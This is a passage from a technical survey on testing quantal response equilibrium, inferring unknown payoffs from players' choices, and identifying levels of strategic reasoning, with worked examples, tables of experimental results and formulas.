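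Suppose players have two actions, and action 2 pays 10 points more than action 1, given how the opponent plays, yet 90% of players choose action 1. Let the error on action 1 be +15 with probability 0.9 and −135 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Let the error on action 2 be +4 or −4 with equal probability. When the error on action 1 is +15, players choose action 1, because action 2's total advantage is at most 14. When it is −135, they choose action 2. Players therefore choose the worse action 90% of the time.

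More generally, suppose the better action's expected payoff is higher by *H* and the target probability for the worse action is *p*. The worse action's error is then α with probability *p* and −*p*α/(1 − *p*) otherwise, with α between *H* and 2*H*. The better action's error only has to be smaller than α − *H*. Each player's expected payoffs depend on the opponent's observed frequencies, so the analyst can repeat the construction for each player separately, and the result is an equilibrium.

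Even if the errors have identical distributions, the action with lower utility can be chosen more often when the errors are correlated. Suppose action 1's utility is 10 points lower than action 2's, and action 2's error is uniform between −60 and 60. Action 1's error is 12 points higher than action 2's, except that totals above 60 wrap round to the bottom of the range, so it is also uniform between −60 and 60. In 90% of cases, action 1's error exceeds action 2's by 12 points, which is enough to overcome the 10-point disadvantage.

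Such errors are far-fetched, but the theorem shows that a good fit in one game is evidence only about the restrictions that the analyst placed on the errors. For the same reason, an analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can't infer them from one game's frequencies. Even logit may restrict behaviour very little. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper in which each player has three actions. Above a certain λ, logit QRE gives one action a probability close to zero and allows almost any split between the other two, as long as the equilibrium action is at least as likely as the other. It is therefore worth computing the full range of frequencies that QRE can produce in a game before treating a close fit as support for it.

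### Restrictions that data can contradict

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with "regular" QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action must become more likely if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same (responsiveness). Within a game, actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than those with lower ones (monotonicity). Monotonicity rules out both examples above, and an analyst can check it in a single game.

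Measuring responsiveness requires comparing behaviour across games. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) systematically varied payoffs and asked players for their beliefs as well as their choices. With this design, researchers can study how people respond to their beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are correct.

Comparing games requires an assumption about how the errors change between them. Researchers usually assume invariance, which means that the distribution of the errors stays the same when payoffs change. Haile and colleagues proved that, under invariance, the action whose expected payoff rises most from one game to another cannot become less likely.

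*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) turned this idea into a statistical test. In the experiment, 96 students played card-matching games with three actions. Two of the games differed only in the row player's payoff when both players chose action 1, which rose from 10 to 20. The table shows the row player's expected payoffs, calculated from the observed action frequencies of both roles.

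| Row player's action | Expected payoff, original game | Expected payoff, altered game | Share, original game | Share, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Action 2 gained most because column players moved towards the action it does well against, yet its share fell. Row players seem to have reacted to the larger number in their own payoff table and overlooked how their opponents would respond. With *u* for expected payoffs, *p* for choice probabilities, and superscripts for the two games, invariance requires

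$$\sum_j (u_j^1-u_j^0)(p_j^1-p_j^0)\ge 0$$

Here the sum is about −0.09. Melo and colleagues tested this inequality and similar ones for cycles of three and four games. These inequalities express a condition called cyclic monotonicity, which must hold whatever the distribution of the errors, so the test does not assume logit errors.

The test rejected quantal response in the pooled data, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0, and row players accounted for the entire statistic. At the individual level, it rejected quantal response for only 29 of the 96 people. This is weak evidence that the other 67 followed the model, because each person made about 40 choices, whereas the simulations that checked the test's accuracy used at least 1,000. On average, individuals violated 42% of their inequalities, but many of these violations were too small to distinguish from chance.

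This test assumes the analyst knows the utility function. When Melo and colleagues repeated it with utility exponents from 1 down to 0.01, the pooled result did not change. They point out that risk aversion has little effect in these games because the payoffs don't vary much.

Aguirregabiria and Xie (2021) instead left utility free and assumed that the analyst knows the error distribution. With logit errors, the log odds of an action equal λ times its utility advantage, so the analyst can infer the advantage from the choice frequencies. Suppose the log odds are 0 when the opponent plays left 40% of the time and 1 when the opponent plays left 60% of the time. Expected utility is linear in the opponent's probability of playing left, so the log odds would be −2 against an opponent who always plays right and +3 against one who always plays left. These are the utility differences in units of 1/λ.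 According to Hoelzemann and colleagues, this approach did not reject QRE for the row player in earlier matching-pennies data.

### Tracing out the error distribution

Hoelzemann and colleagues dropped both assumptions, so neither the utility function nor the error distribution has a known form. They do assume that both stay fixed across games. Their main example is a version of matching pennies, with the row player's payoff first:

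| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | $m_1$, 8 | 8, 16 |
| D | 8, $m_2$ | 16, 8 |

In this example, a payoff of 8 has a utility of 0 and a payoff of 16 has a utility of 1. If the column player chooses L with probability *q*, the row player's utility advantage from choosing U is $[1+u(m_1)]q-1$.

Suppose the experimenter keeps $m_1$ at 16 and changes only $m_2$. A higher $m_2$ makes L more attractive to the column player, so *q* changes while the row player's own payoffs stay the same. The row player's advantage from U is 2*q* − 1 for any utility function. Plotting the share of row players who choose U against this advantage therefore traces the cumulative distribution of the errors.

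Suppose 50% choose U when *q* is 0.5, 60% when it is 0.6 and 80% when it is 0.7. The advantages are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A logit curve through the first two points would predict only 69% at the third, so these errors are not logistic. A share other than 50% at *q* = 0.5 would indicate a bias towards one of the actions.

Now the experimenter raises $m_1$ to 30 and varies $m_2$ again. The only new unknown is *u*(30). If 60% choose U when *q* is 0.4, the advantage there must again be 0.2, which makes *u*(30) equal to 2. Linear utility would have given 2.75, so these players are risk-averse. The advantage then reaches 0.4 when *q* is about 0.47, so QRE predicts that 80% will choose U there, as they did at *q* = 0.7 in the first series. If they don't, no remaining parameter can explain the difference, and the data contradict QRE.

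This is an over-identification test: the games supply more equations than there are unknowns. In general the equations have the form

$$F^{-1}(p)=a+bq$$

where *p* is the player's own choice probability, *F* is the distribution of the difference between the two errors, and *a* and *b* depend only on the player's own payoffs. The straight line comes from expected utility. The analyst can use the observed *q* because QRE assumes that beliefs are correct. Invariance requires the same *F* for every value of $m_1$.

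Hoelzemann and colleagues approximate utility with a polynomial and the errors with a mixture of two normal distributions. They fit these by maximum likelihood, then allow behaviour to depart from QRE for about half the payoff combinations and test whether this improves the fit. Their test can detect some wrong beliefs that an earlier test by Xie misses, such as those of a player who always underestimates *q* by 20 percentage points.

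### What wrong assumptions do to the test

To check the test, Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players in a QRE with a utility exponent of 0.6 and non-logistic errors. They generated 1,000 data sets with 200 rounds, as if from one participant in each role, and 1,000 with 2,000 rounds. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject QRE in about 5% of these data sets.

| Analyst's assumptions | 200 rounds, symmetric errors | 200 rounds, skewed errors | 2,000 rounds, symmetric errors | 2,000 rounds, skewed errors |
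|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and errors both flexible | 9% | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| Linear utility, correct errors | 36% | 18% | 100% | 94% |
| Correct utility, logit errors | 8% | 52% | 33% | 100% |

With 2,000 rounds, a single wrong assumption led to false rejection of QRE more than 90% of the time in three of the four cases. More data made this worse because the test became better at detecting the wrong assumption, which the analyst would mistake for a failure of QRE. The flexible version rejected slightly too often, especially with 200 rounds and skewed errors.

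A flexible test could also go wrong by accepting QRE whatever the data. When both simulated players had the same level, from 1 to 3, the test rejected QRE at least 98% of the time with 2,000 rounds. With 200 rounds, it rejected QRE for almost all level-3 pairs, but for only 26% to 70% of the pairs at levels 1 and 2.

### The experiment in Vienna

Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran the game with 100 students, 50 in each role, who each played 200 rounds against changing opponents. The payoffs $m_1$ and $m_2$ varied independently from 10 to 48 in steps of two. They tested QRE on all the choices together, rejecting it at the 5% level if the statistic exceeded 12.6. They also tested whether each participant responded quantally to opponents' actual choice frequencies.

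| Assumptions | Pooled test statistic | Participants for whom the test rejected quantal response |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, logit errors | 245.7 | 70% |
| Flexible utility, logit errors | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Linear utility, flexible errors | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Both flexible | 93.8 | 30% |

In the pooled data, flexible utility helped a good deal under logit but hardly at all once the errors were flexible. An analyst who had tried only logit could have mistaken the shape of the errors for risk aversion. When both utility and errors were flexible, estimated utility was close to linear up to payoffs of about 40. Flexible utility still helped at the individual level, perhaps because some people were more risk-averse than others.

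Small and very large mistakes were more common in the estimated error distribution than in a logistic one, and moderate mistakes were less common. Participants also favoured the action at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. Logit has no term for this bias, so an analyst who uses it should randomise the positions of the actions.

The pooled test rejected QRE under every set of assumptions, but with 10,000 choices in each role, it can detect even small departures from the model. QRE with flexible errors still achieved over 90% of the possible improvement in log-likelihood over random choice, so it describes most of the pattern in this game despite being wrong in detail.

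Lower statistical power probably doesn't fully explain the drop from 70% to 30% of participants. In simulations with 200 rounds, the individual test detected at least about 94% of players whose opponents reasoned one level further than they did. It also wrongly rejected 8 to 13% of players who did respond to their opponents' actual frequencies, so some of the remaining 30% may be wrong rejections. Those correctly responding players were level-k reasoners matched with opponents exactly one level below them, so passing the test doesn't show that someone reasoned their way to an equilibrium.

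*Games and Economic Behavior* published a later version of the paper in 2026, according to RePEc's list of Erhao Xie's publications. The figures in that version may differ from those in the 2024 working paper.

### Do errors stay the same when payoffs change?

The assumption of an invariant error distribution is easiest to doubt when the stakes change. People may concentrate harder for more money and make smaller errors, or they may judge payoffs in relative terms, so that larger payoffs bring larger errors. Haile and colleagues review conflicting evidence. A single error distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players name claims and the lower claim earns a bonus. But a formal test on auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and two other studies suggested that the noise depends on the scale of the payoffs. Others found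 that it changes as players gain experience. Hoelzemann and colleagues randomised the order of the payoffs, which at least keeps experience from rising with the stakes.

A failure of invariance can resemble risk aversion, since both can weaken the response to a large payoff. In the Vienna game, the other payoffs help to separate them. Suppose errors are logistic with λ = 2 and the row player's utility from a large $m_1$ is 4, on a scale where 16 has a utility of 1. The row player then chooses U half the time when *q* is 0.2. If the high stakes halve λ, choices respond half as strongly to *q*, but the row player still chooses U half the time when *q* is 0.2. If λ stays at 2 and the utility of $m_1$ is only 1.5, choices respond just as weakly, but the row player chooses U half the time when *q* is 0.4. This comparison works only if players have no bias towards one action, or if the analyst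 has already measured the bias.

A more direct check is to run the same game twice, with every payoff multiplied by a constant in the second version. If utility is linear and the logit error distribution is the same in both versions, doubling the payoffs should double the log odds, provided beliefs don't change. If the log odds barely change, players are probably responding to relative payoffs, and a λ estimated from one version will predict badly in the other.

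Haile and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that a player's errors stay the same when only the opponent's payoffs change. This is more plausible because the player's own payoff table is unchanged. It still implies, at least with two actions, that an action must become more likely as its expected advantage grows. But the analyst can no longer require the same error distribution at every value of the player's own payoffs, so the test loses much of its power.

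They also propose a test that removes actions instead of changing payoffs. If the opponent's behaviour stays the same, removing one action should not make the player less likely to choose any of the others. The experimenter can keep the opponent's behaviour the same by giving the opponent payoffs that do not depend on what the player does. The test allows errors to change with the stakes, but assumes that the errors on the remaining actions do not depend on which other actions are available.

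Rejecting QRE in any of these tests does not show which assumption failed. Players' beliefs may be wrong, players may care about each other's earnings, or the errors may have changed between games. The evidence is clearest when the experimenter keeps the player's own payoffs within a narrow range, varies the opponent's payoffs widely, and repeats a few games at higher stakes to check invariance directly.

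## Inferring payoffs the analyst does not know

In the analyses so far, the experimenter set the payoffs and the analyst estimated how people responded to them. Outside the laboratory, the analyst often observes people's choices but not their payoffs. For example, an auction site records every bid but not what the object was worth to each bidder, and it needs those values to predict what people would do under different rules. Inverse game theory infers payoffs from choices. This always requires a model of behaviour, and a wrong model can give badly wrong payoffs.

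### What exact equilibrium leaves open

If every payoff in a game is zero, any behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. An analyst who assumes only that players are in equilibrium therefore cannot rule out that they were indifferent between all outcomes.

An unknown payoff is easier to infer when the analyst knows most of the others. In Ochs's game, the row player gets 4 if the players choose U and L, 1 if they choose D and R, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the analyst does not know the 4 and calls it *x*. A row player in equilibrium chooses both actions only if they give the same expected payoff, so *xq* = 1 − *q*, where *q* is the column player's probability of L. The equilibrium *q* of 0.2 then gives *x* = 4. If the 1 were also unknown, the equation would have two unknowns, and any pair of payoffs in which the first is four times the second would fit. If the players always chose U and L, the analyst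 would learn only that *x* is at least zero.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole set of payoffs consistent with play instead of picking one member. Even the set can be impossible to estimate. Suppose play is an exact equilibrium in which the column player always chooses L. If the row player always chooses D, then D's payoff against L must be at least as high as U's. If the row player instead chooses U with probability 1 in 10,000, the two payoffs must be equal. In the second case, an analyst who watches 1,000 rounds has about a 90% chance of never seeing U, and then cannot tell which condition applies.

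Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that players choose every action they use with at least some minimum probability π. With *n* actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the number of observations needed in the worst case is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\pi))}+\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the acceptable error in the estimated set and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use, and the second is the cost of estimating how often they use them. If players are only approximately in equilibrium, and could each gain up to α by switching, no minimum probability is needed. For small ε, the requirement becomes proportional to (*n* + ln(1/δ))/(ε²α), so halving α doubles it. In both cases, more data locate the set more accurately but do not make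 the set itself any smaller.

### What mistakes reveal

In the Stackelberg games described earlier, the frequency of a follower's mistakes revealed the size of payoff gaps. Noisy choices can likewise narrow the set of possible payoffs. The table shows two possible sets of payoffs for a player with three actions.

| Action | First version, other plays L | First version, other plays R | Second version, other plays L | Second version, other plays R |
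|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

In both versions, A is best if the other player chooses L less than 25% of the time, C is best above 75%, and B is best in between. A player who never makes mistakes would therefore behave the same way in both, whatever the opponent did, but a logit player with λ = 1 would not. If the opponent chooses L half the time, C has an expected payoff of 2 in the first version and 1 in the second, so the logit player chooses it 21% of the time in the first and 9% in the second.

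*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a moderator who privately recommends actions and sees whether players follow the advice. If players best respond, very different payoffs can be consistent with their behaviour even after the moderator has tried every possible recommendation. If players respond noisily, the moderator can learn each player's payoffs up to changes that never affect the ranking of actions, such as a change of scale. This holds for almost all games without weakly dominated actions, which are actions that never give a higher payoff than some alternative and sometimes give a lower one.

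Their noisy players are unusual in that they depart from a recommendation only for an action that is at least as good. The method uses which departures occur and ignores how often, but this is still enough to separate the two versions above. In the first version, A and C are equally good when the opponent chooses L 50% of the time, and in the second, when the opponent does so 58% of the time. A perfect player's choices never reveal this comparison, because B is better than A and C at those points.

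The closer players are to perfect, the longer the moderator has to wait for an informative departure. To check whether a player would switch to a particular action, Alanqary and colleagues show that it is enough to observe

$$m\,e^{\beta C}\ln(1/\delta)$$

responses, where *m* is the number of actions, β is the precision and *C* is an upper limit on payoff differences. With three actions and a 5% risk of error, this is about 66 responses when β*C* is 2 and about 200,000 when it is 10.

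The bound is lowest at β = 0 only because these players never choose anything worse than the recommendation. Ordinary logit players with λ = 0 choose at random, so their choices reveal nothing about their payoffs. The logit formula depends on a payoff gap Δ only through λΔ, so the earlier counts for estimating λ also apply to estimating Δ when λ is known. The estimate is again most precise at a moderate level of noise, with λΔ near 2.4. When λΔ is 10, a 10% standard error requires about 22,000 choices.

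### One unknown payoff under logit response

In Ochs's game with *x* unknown, let *p* be the share of row players who choose U. The logit formula gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda\,[xq-(1-q)]$$

and solving for the payoff gives

$$x=\frac{1}{q}\left[1-q+\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) derives the corresponding formula for any 2×2 game. Suppose 50 of 70 row players chose U and 20 of 70 column players chose L, as in one of the invented data sets used earlier. The estimate of *x* then depends heavily on λ.

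| Assumed λ | Estimated *x* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 2.14 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| ∞ (Nash equilibrium) | 2.5 |

The Nash estimate uses only *q*. It leaves out the 71% of row players who chose U, which is the direct evidence that they found U more attractive than D. The assumption about beliefs matters just as much. If row players were at level 1, they would expect L half the time whatever the column players did. Replacing the observed *q* with 0.5 and keeping λ at 2.14 gives an *x* of only 1.9.

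The analyst knows the column players' payoffs and can therefore estimate the missing λ from their choices. Their half of the QRE equations gives λ = 2.14, and therefore *x* = 4. This works only if players in both roles have the same precision and value money in the same way. With 70 people per role, the standard error of *x* is about 1, and reducing it to 0.4 would take about 400 per role.

### When the precision is unknown too

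In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an analyst who doesn't know one player's payoffs doesn't know the other's either. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case under logit QRE with a known precision. A game with *m* actions for one player and *n* for the other gives *m* + *n* − 2 independent log odds, so a 3×3 game gives four equations for nine unknown payoffs.

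The analyst can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the two players' actions. In a pricing game, for example, the features might be sales and profit margins, and the analyst would estimate a weight for each. The weights are identified if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights, so a 3×3 game allows at most four weights. When the weights are identified, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. If there are too few independent equations, the method returns a set of possible weights.

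Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) extended this approach to an unknown precision, λ, in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. To fix the scale of utility, they assume that the analyst knows the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They prove that the weights and λ are then jointly identified if and only if Liao and colleagues' condition holds and players do not choose uniformly at random. Their method estimates λ times the weights by least squares, then divides by the λ that gives the weights their assumed size.

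Virk and colleagues simulated 10×10 games with five feature weights of overall size 1, a true λ of 0.5 and 10,000 observations. The estimated weights had an average error of 0.50 when they assumed a λ of 1, and 1.04 when they assumed 0.25. Almost all of this error is in the scale of the weights, because doubling the assumed λ halves the estimates and halving it doubles them. The estimates therefore still show the relative importance of the features.

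With λ estimated, the new method's error was 0.12, slightly below the older method's 0.14 with the correct λ. The new method also used the true size of the weights, which the older one did not, so its lower error does not show that estimating λ is better than knowing it. An analyst who assumes the wrong size would get weights that are too large or too small by the same factor.

### Tests against known payoffs

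Barbara et al. and Alanqary et al. support their results with proofs. The two papers on zero-sum games add only simulations, in which players follow the assumed model exactly. To find out how well payoff recovery works with real people, researchers can treat a known payoff in experimental data as unknown, estimate it, and compare the estimate with the true value.

Noti did this with an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. It covered twelve 2×2 games in 108 sessions, each with eight players who played one game for 200 rounds. Noti hid the eight payoffs of each game one at a time and estimated each from the average choice frequencies in a session. Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, the comparison included four other methods:

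- In action-sampling equilibrium, players best respond to a sample of 12 past choices by their opponents.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players draw six past payoffs for each of their own actions and choose the action with the highest total.
- In impulse-balance equilibrium, the payoffs a player misses by choosing one action balance those missed by choosing the other, with losses counted twice.
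- Quantal regret does not assume equilibrium. For each candidate payoff, it computes the player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned per round by always choosing the better action. The estimate is an average of the candidates that gives more weight to those with less regret.

All the estimates had to lie between 0 and 22, the range of payoffs in the experiment.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Within 3 points of the truth |
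|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

All four behavioural equilibrium models had significantly smaller squared errors than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret's were smaller still, but the difference was significant only against impulse balance. The four models came within 3 points of the truth slightly more often than quantal regret did, but a few large errors raised their overall squared error. Such errors can arise in QRE because its formula divides by *q*, so when opponents rarely choose L, a small departure from the model becomes a large error in *x*. Quantal regret averages over the whole permitted range, which tends to pull uncertain estimates towards the middle.

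The results probably overstate how well QRE and the two sampling models perform. Their parameters, including a λ of 1.05, were fitted to the same experiment with all payoffs known, which an analyst who did not know a payoff could not do. Quantal regret used a rule-of-thumb parameter, and choosing it from the other eleven games did not change the ranking.

### Why the level-0 rule matters

Players in that experiment had 200 rounds in which to approach an equilibrium. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, instead studied how people play a game the first time they see it. Workers on Mechanical Turk each played 24 symmetric 3×3 games with random payoffs from 0 to 100. The researchers then rewrote each payoff as a quantity of some good, times a value *v* per unit, plus a payment that could be negative. They used each model to estimate *v* and the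 model's behavioural parameters from the choices, quantities and payments. The players saw only the total payoffs, so the test excludes any mistakes people might make in working out what a quantity of the good is worth to them.

The known payments fix the scale of utility. When Chui and colleagues set them to zero, the estimates of *v* were wrong by up to a factor of ten, because the models could no longer separate *v* from λ.

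They compared two level-0 rules. Under the usual uniform rule, level-0 players choose without regard to payoffs, so any choice the model attributes to level 0 provides no information about *v*. Under their alternative, quantal-linear4, level-0 players respond to payoffs without predicting what others will do. This rule mixes uniform choice with four noisy preferences, for actions with a high maximum payoff, a high minimum payoff, a high total payoff for both players, or a small difference between the players' payoffs. They also added each level-0 rule to QRE, with the remaining players responding quantally to the whole population. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true *v*.

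| Model | *v* = 5 | *v* = 20 | *v* = 40 | *v* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 29% | 20% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| QRE with uniform level 0 | 827% | 37% | 13% | 10% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, uniform level 0 | 193% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, quantal-linear4 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| QRE with quantal-linear4 | 8% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Quantal-linear4 alone | 13% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

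The very large errors at low values probably have a numerical cause. Chui and colleagues drew the quantities from a range inversely proportional to *v*, so the likelihood depends only on the ratio of the estimated value to the true one. Apart from chance, the percentage error should therefore be the same in every column, as it nearly is for plain QRE and the models with quantal-linear4. In the other rows, the search for the maximum may have stopped near its starting point or at a limit, which would produce a far larger percentage error when the true value is 5 than when it is 80.

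The richer level-0 rule still does better in the columns for higher values, which give a fairer comparison. At *v* = 40, it reduces the error from 13% to 6% for QRE and from 9% to 5% for the cognitive hierarchy. With the rule included, the two models' errors differ by only about one percentage point. Strategic reasoning still matters, since quantal-linear4 alone has an error of 11%. At *v* = 80, the differences are smaller, and the confidence intervals with and without the richer rule overlap.

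Errors in *v* carry over to predictions. Chui and colleagues estimated each model on half the games and predicted players' average earnings in the other half. Across the five values of *v* they tried, the cognitive hierarchy model with quantal-linear4 was off by 7 to 12% and plain QRE by 12 to 24%. Nash equilibrium was off by at least 30%, so an analyst using it to choose between two sets of auction rules could easily pick the worse one.

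## Identifying levels of reasoning

Analysts can't observe how many steps ahead someone reasons, and a choice is weak evidence of it. Players at several levels may choose the same action. The analyst also has to assume how level-0 players choose, and a different assumption can change the level assigned to every player. People who never think in levels may also make the same choices for other reasons.

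### Levels that repeat an action

Suppose two people each claim some of ten identical items, and receive what they claimed only if the claims add up to ten or less. If level-0 players claim seven, a level-1 player claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects the other player to claim three and so claims seven, as level 0 does. Every even level claims seven and every odd level claims three, so no amount of data from this game could separate level 0 from level 2. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more general version with several types of item.

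A game is level-K distinguishable if error-free players at levels 0 to K all choose different actions. When the number of actions is finite, the chain of best responses must eventually repeat an action, so every such game has a largest K for which it is distinguishable. This maximum is 1 in the division game and 2 in the running game, where level 3 repeats level 2's choice of M.

Zhang and Sarkar designed a deeper game to test language models, in which five players sit in a ring. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. If level 0 picks 20, levels 1 to 9 pick 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 picks 20 again, so the game can distinguish levels only up to 9. A player who has only noticed a pattern and keeps subtracting 3 can also be detected, because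 the correct pick jumps up to 18 at level 4.

### A rule that nobody observes

In the 11–20 game, devised by Arad and Rubinstein, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other earns 20 more. Level 0 picks 20, the obvious naive choice, so level 1 picks 19, level 2 picks 18, and so on. Goeree, Louis and Zhang put the numbers in a row of boxes, running from 19 down to 11 and then 20, and gave the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the opponent's. If level 0 still picks 20, level 1 now picks 11 and level 9 picks 19, yet most people chose 19 or 20.

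In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 72 students in teams of two. Each student sent their teammate a suggested choice and a message arguing for it, before seeing the teammate's own suggestion and message. A random draw then decided whose final choice counted for the team, so students had a reason to explain their thinking.

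Research assistants who read the messages placed 31 students at level 0. Only 12 of these students suggested 20, while eight suggested 19 and the rest suggested various other boxes. Level 1's best response to this mix is 19. Level 2 picks 20, because no box lies to the left of 19. A choice of 19 can therefore indicate level 1 or level 9, depending on how level 0 is assumed to choose.

Students' stated beliefs about naive players weaken this explanation of the popularity of 19. Level-1 players respond to what they think naive players do, and the 21 students who stated such a belief were closer to the usual assumption, putting an average of 70% of the weight on 20. A player with that average belief would expect 25 points from choosing 11 and only about 21 from choosing 19, and so would still choose 11.

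Wang and colleagues also ran Nagel's guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average. Of the 35 students who stated a belief about naive play, only 13 named 50, the average that analysts usually assume level-1 players expect. The mean belief was 57.6, and a player who held it would guess 38 instead of 33. An analyst who assumed a belief of 50 would treat the difference as error.

### Other reasons for the same choice

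Of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 in the rearranged game, 34 wrote about securing a safe payoff. These students may not have thought about the other team's choice at all. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) propose another possibility, that a player accepts that others may be rational but cannot model them, and so cannot predict their choices. Such players include people who suspect that their opponents reason further than they do, which a level-k player never believes.

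Even people who reason in levels may stop before they reach their limit. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov et al. (2012) explain a player's observed level in a guessing game by the player's beliefs about level 0, expectations about others' levels, and the number of steps the player can manage. Someone who can manage five steps but expects opponents to be at level 1 will act like a level-2 player, so the observed level is only a lower bound on the number of steps the player can manage.

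### Changing a distant player's payoffs

Ring games can measure depth of reasoning without an assumption about how level-0 players behave. Suppose four players each choose red or blue. Player 1 earns 10 for matching player 2, player 2 for matching player 3, and player 3 for matching player 4. Player 4 earns more by choosing red, whatever player 1 does. In a second game, player 4 earns more by choosing blue, and the other players' payoffs stay the same.

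A rational person in player 4's seat switches from red to blue. A person in player 3's seat has a reason to switch only if they believe that player 4 is rational. In player 2's seat, they must also believe that player 3 believes this, and in player 1's seat they need one more level of belief. The experimenter puts each person in every seat and records the farthest seat from player 4 in which they still respond to the change.

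The method needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some change has no effect on certain people. Here, the assumption is that people who do not reason as far as player 4's payoffs choose the same action in both games. If they instead guessed at random in each game, a quarter of them would pick red and then blue by chance and appear to reason one step further than they do.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, used this approach and found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs of this kind, and 22% held at least third-order ones. By subtraction, 7% were not rational, 22% were rational but did not believe that others were, 27% held only the first-order belief, and 22% stopped at second-order beliefs. Subjects reasoned more deeply than in most level-k studies, where few people get past level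 2.

The layout of a ring game may encourage people to trace the chain. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can invalidate the inferred depth of reasoning, and propose a new class of ring games in response. The depth measured in a ring game also reflects what people believe about others, so it may be lower than the depth they are capable of. In a version with sequential moves, Jin found that ability limited only about half of the people at the second and third orders.

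### Watching what players look up

In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, subjects opened boxes to see the targets and limits, and which boxes they opened can rule out some levels. A level-1 player needs their own target and the partner's limits. A level-2 player has to predict a level-1 guess by the partner, which depends on the partner's target and the player's own limits. A subject who never opened the box with the partner's target cannot have calculated the level-2 guess, even if they happened to choose it.

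The reverse inference is weaker, because people may look at a number without using it. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) describes an eye-tracking study of similar games on a two-dimensional grid. When the researchers resampled each person's data, only 8 of 17 people kept the same level in at least 95% of the resamples. Even a detailed record of eye movements did not reliably identify the others' levels.

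### Eliciting beliefs and strategies together

Level-k is a theory about beliefs, so the most direct way to identify a subject's level is to ask what they believe. Researchers who did so usually estimated one set of levels from beliefs and another from choices. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) required a level to fit both at once.

In the experiment, 394 students each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing opponents. In each round, each player earned 25 if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated, depending on the treatment. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. The game continued after each round with probability 0.75, so it lasted four rounds on average. If the game had only one round, every level above 0 would defect, so these levels can differ only in their strategy for the whole repeated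 game.

Before each game, students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate answers. In the first game, they did not know this question was coming until after they had chosen, so it could not influence their choice.

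In the treatment that paid 32 for cooperation, two students chose to always defect but held different beliefs about others. One was certain that others would always defect, which fits level 2. The other gave a 50% chance each to constant defection and a strategy that punishes each defection twice, which fits neither level 1 nor level 2. A level-1 player with uniform beliefs would also have chosen to always defect, so beliefs are needed to tell these cases apart.

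The model assumes that level 0 chooses uniformly among the ten strategies. A single tolerance, η, limits how far people may depart from the theory:

- Level-1 players hold beliefs within η of uniform.
- Level-2 players hold beliefs within η of some distribution over the strategies that a level-1 player might choose. These are the strategies within η of a best response to uniform beliefs.
- Players at both levels choose a strategy within η of a best response to their own stated beliefs.

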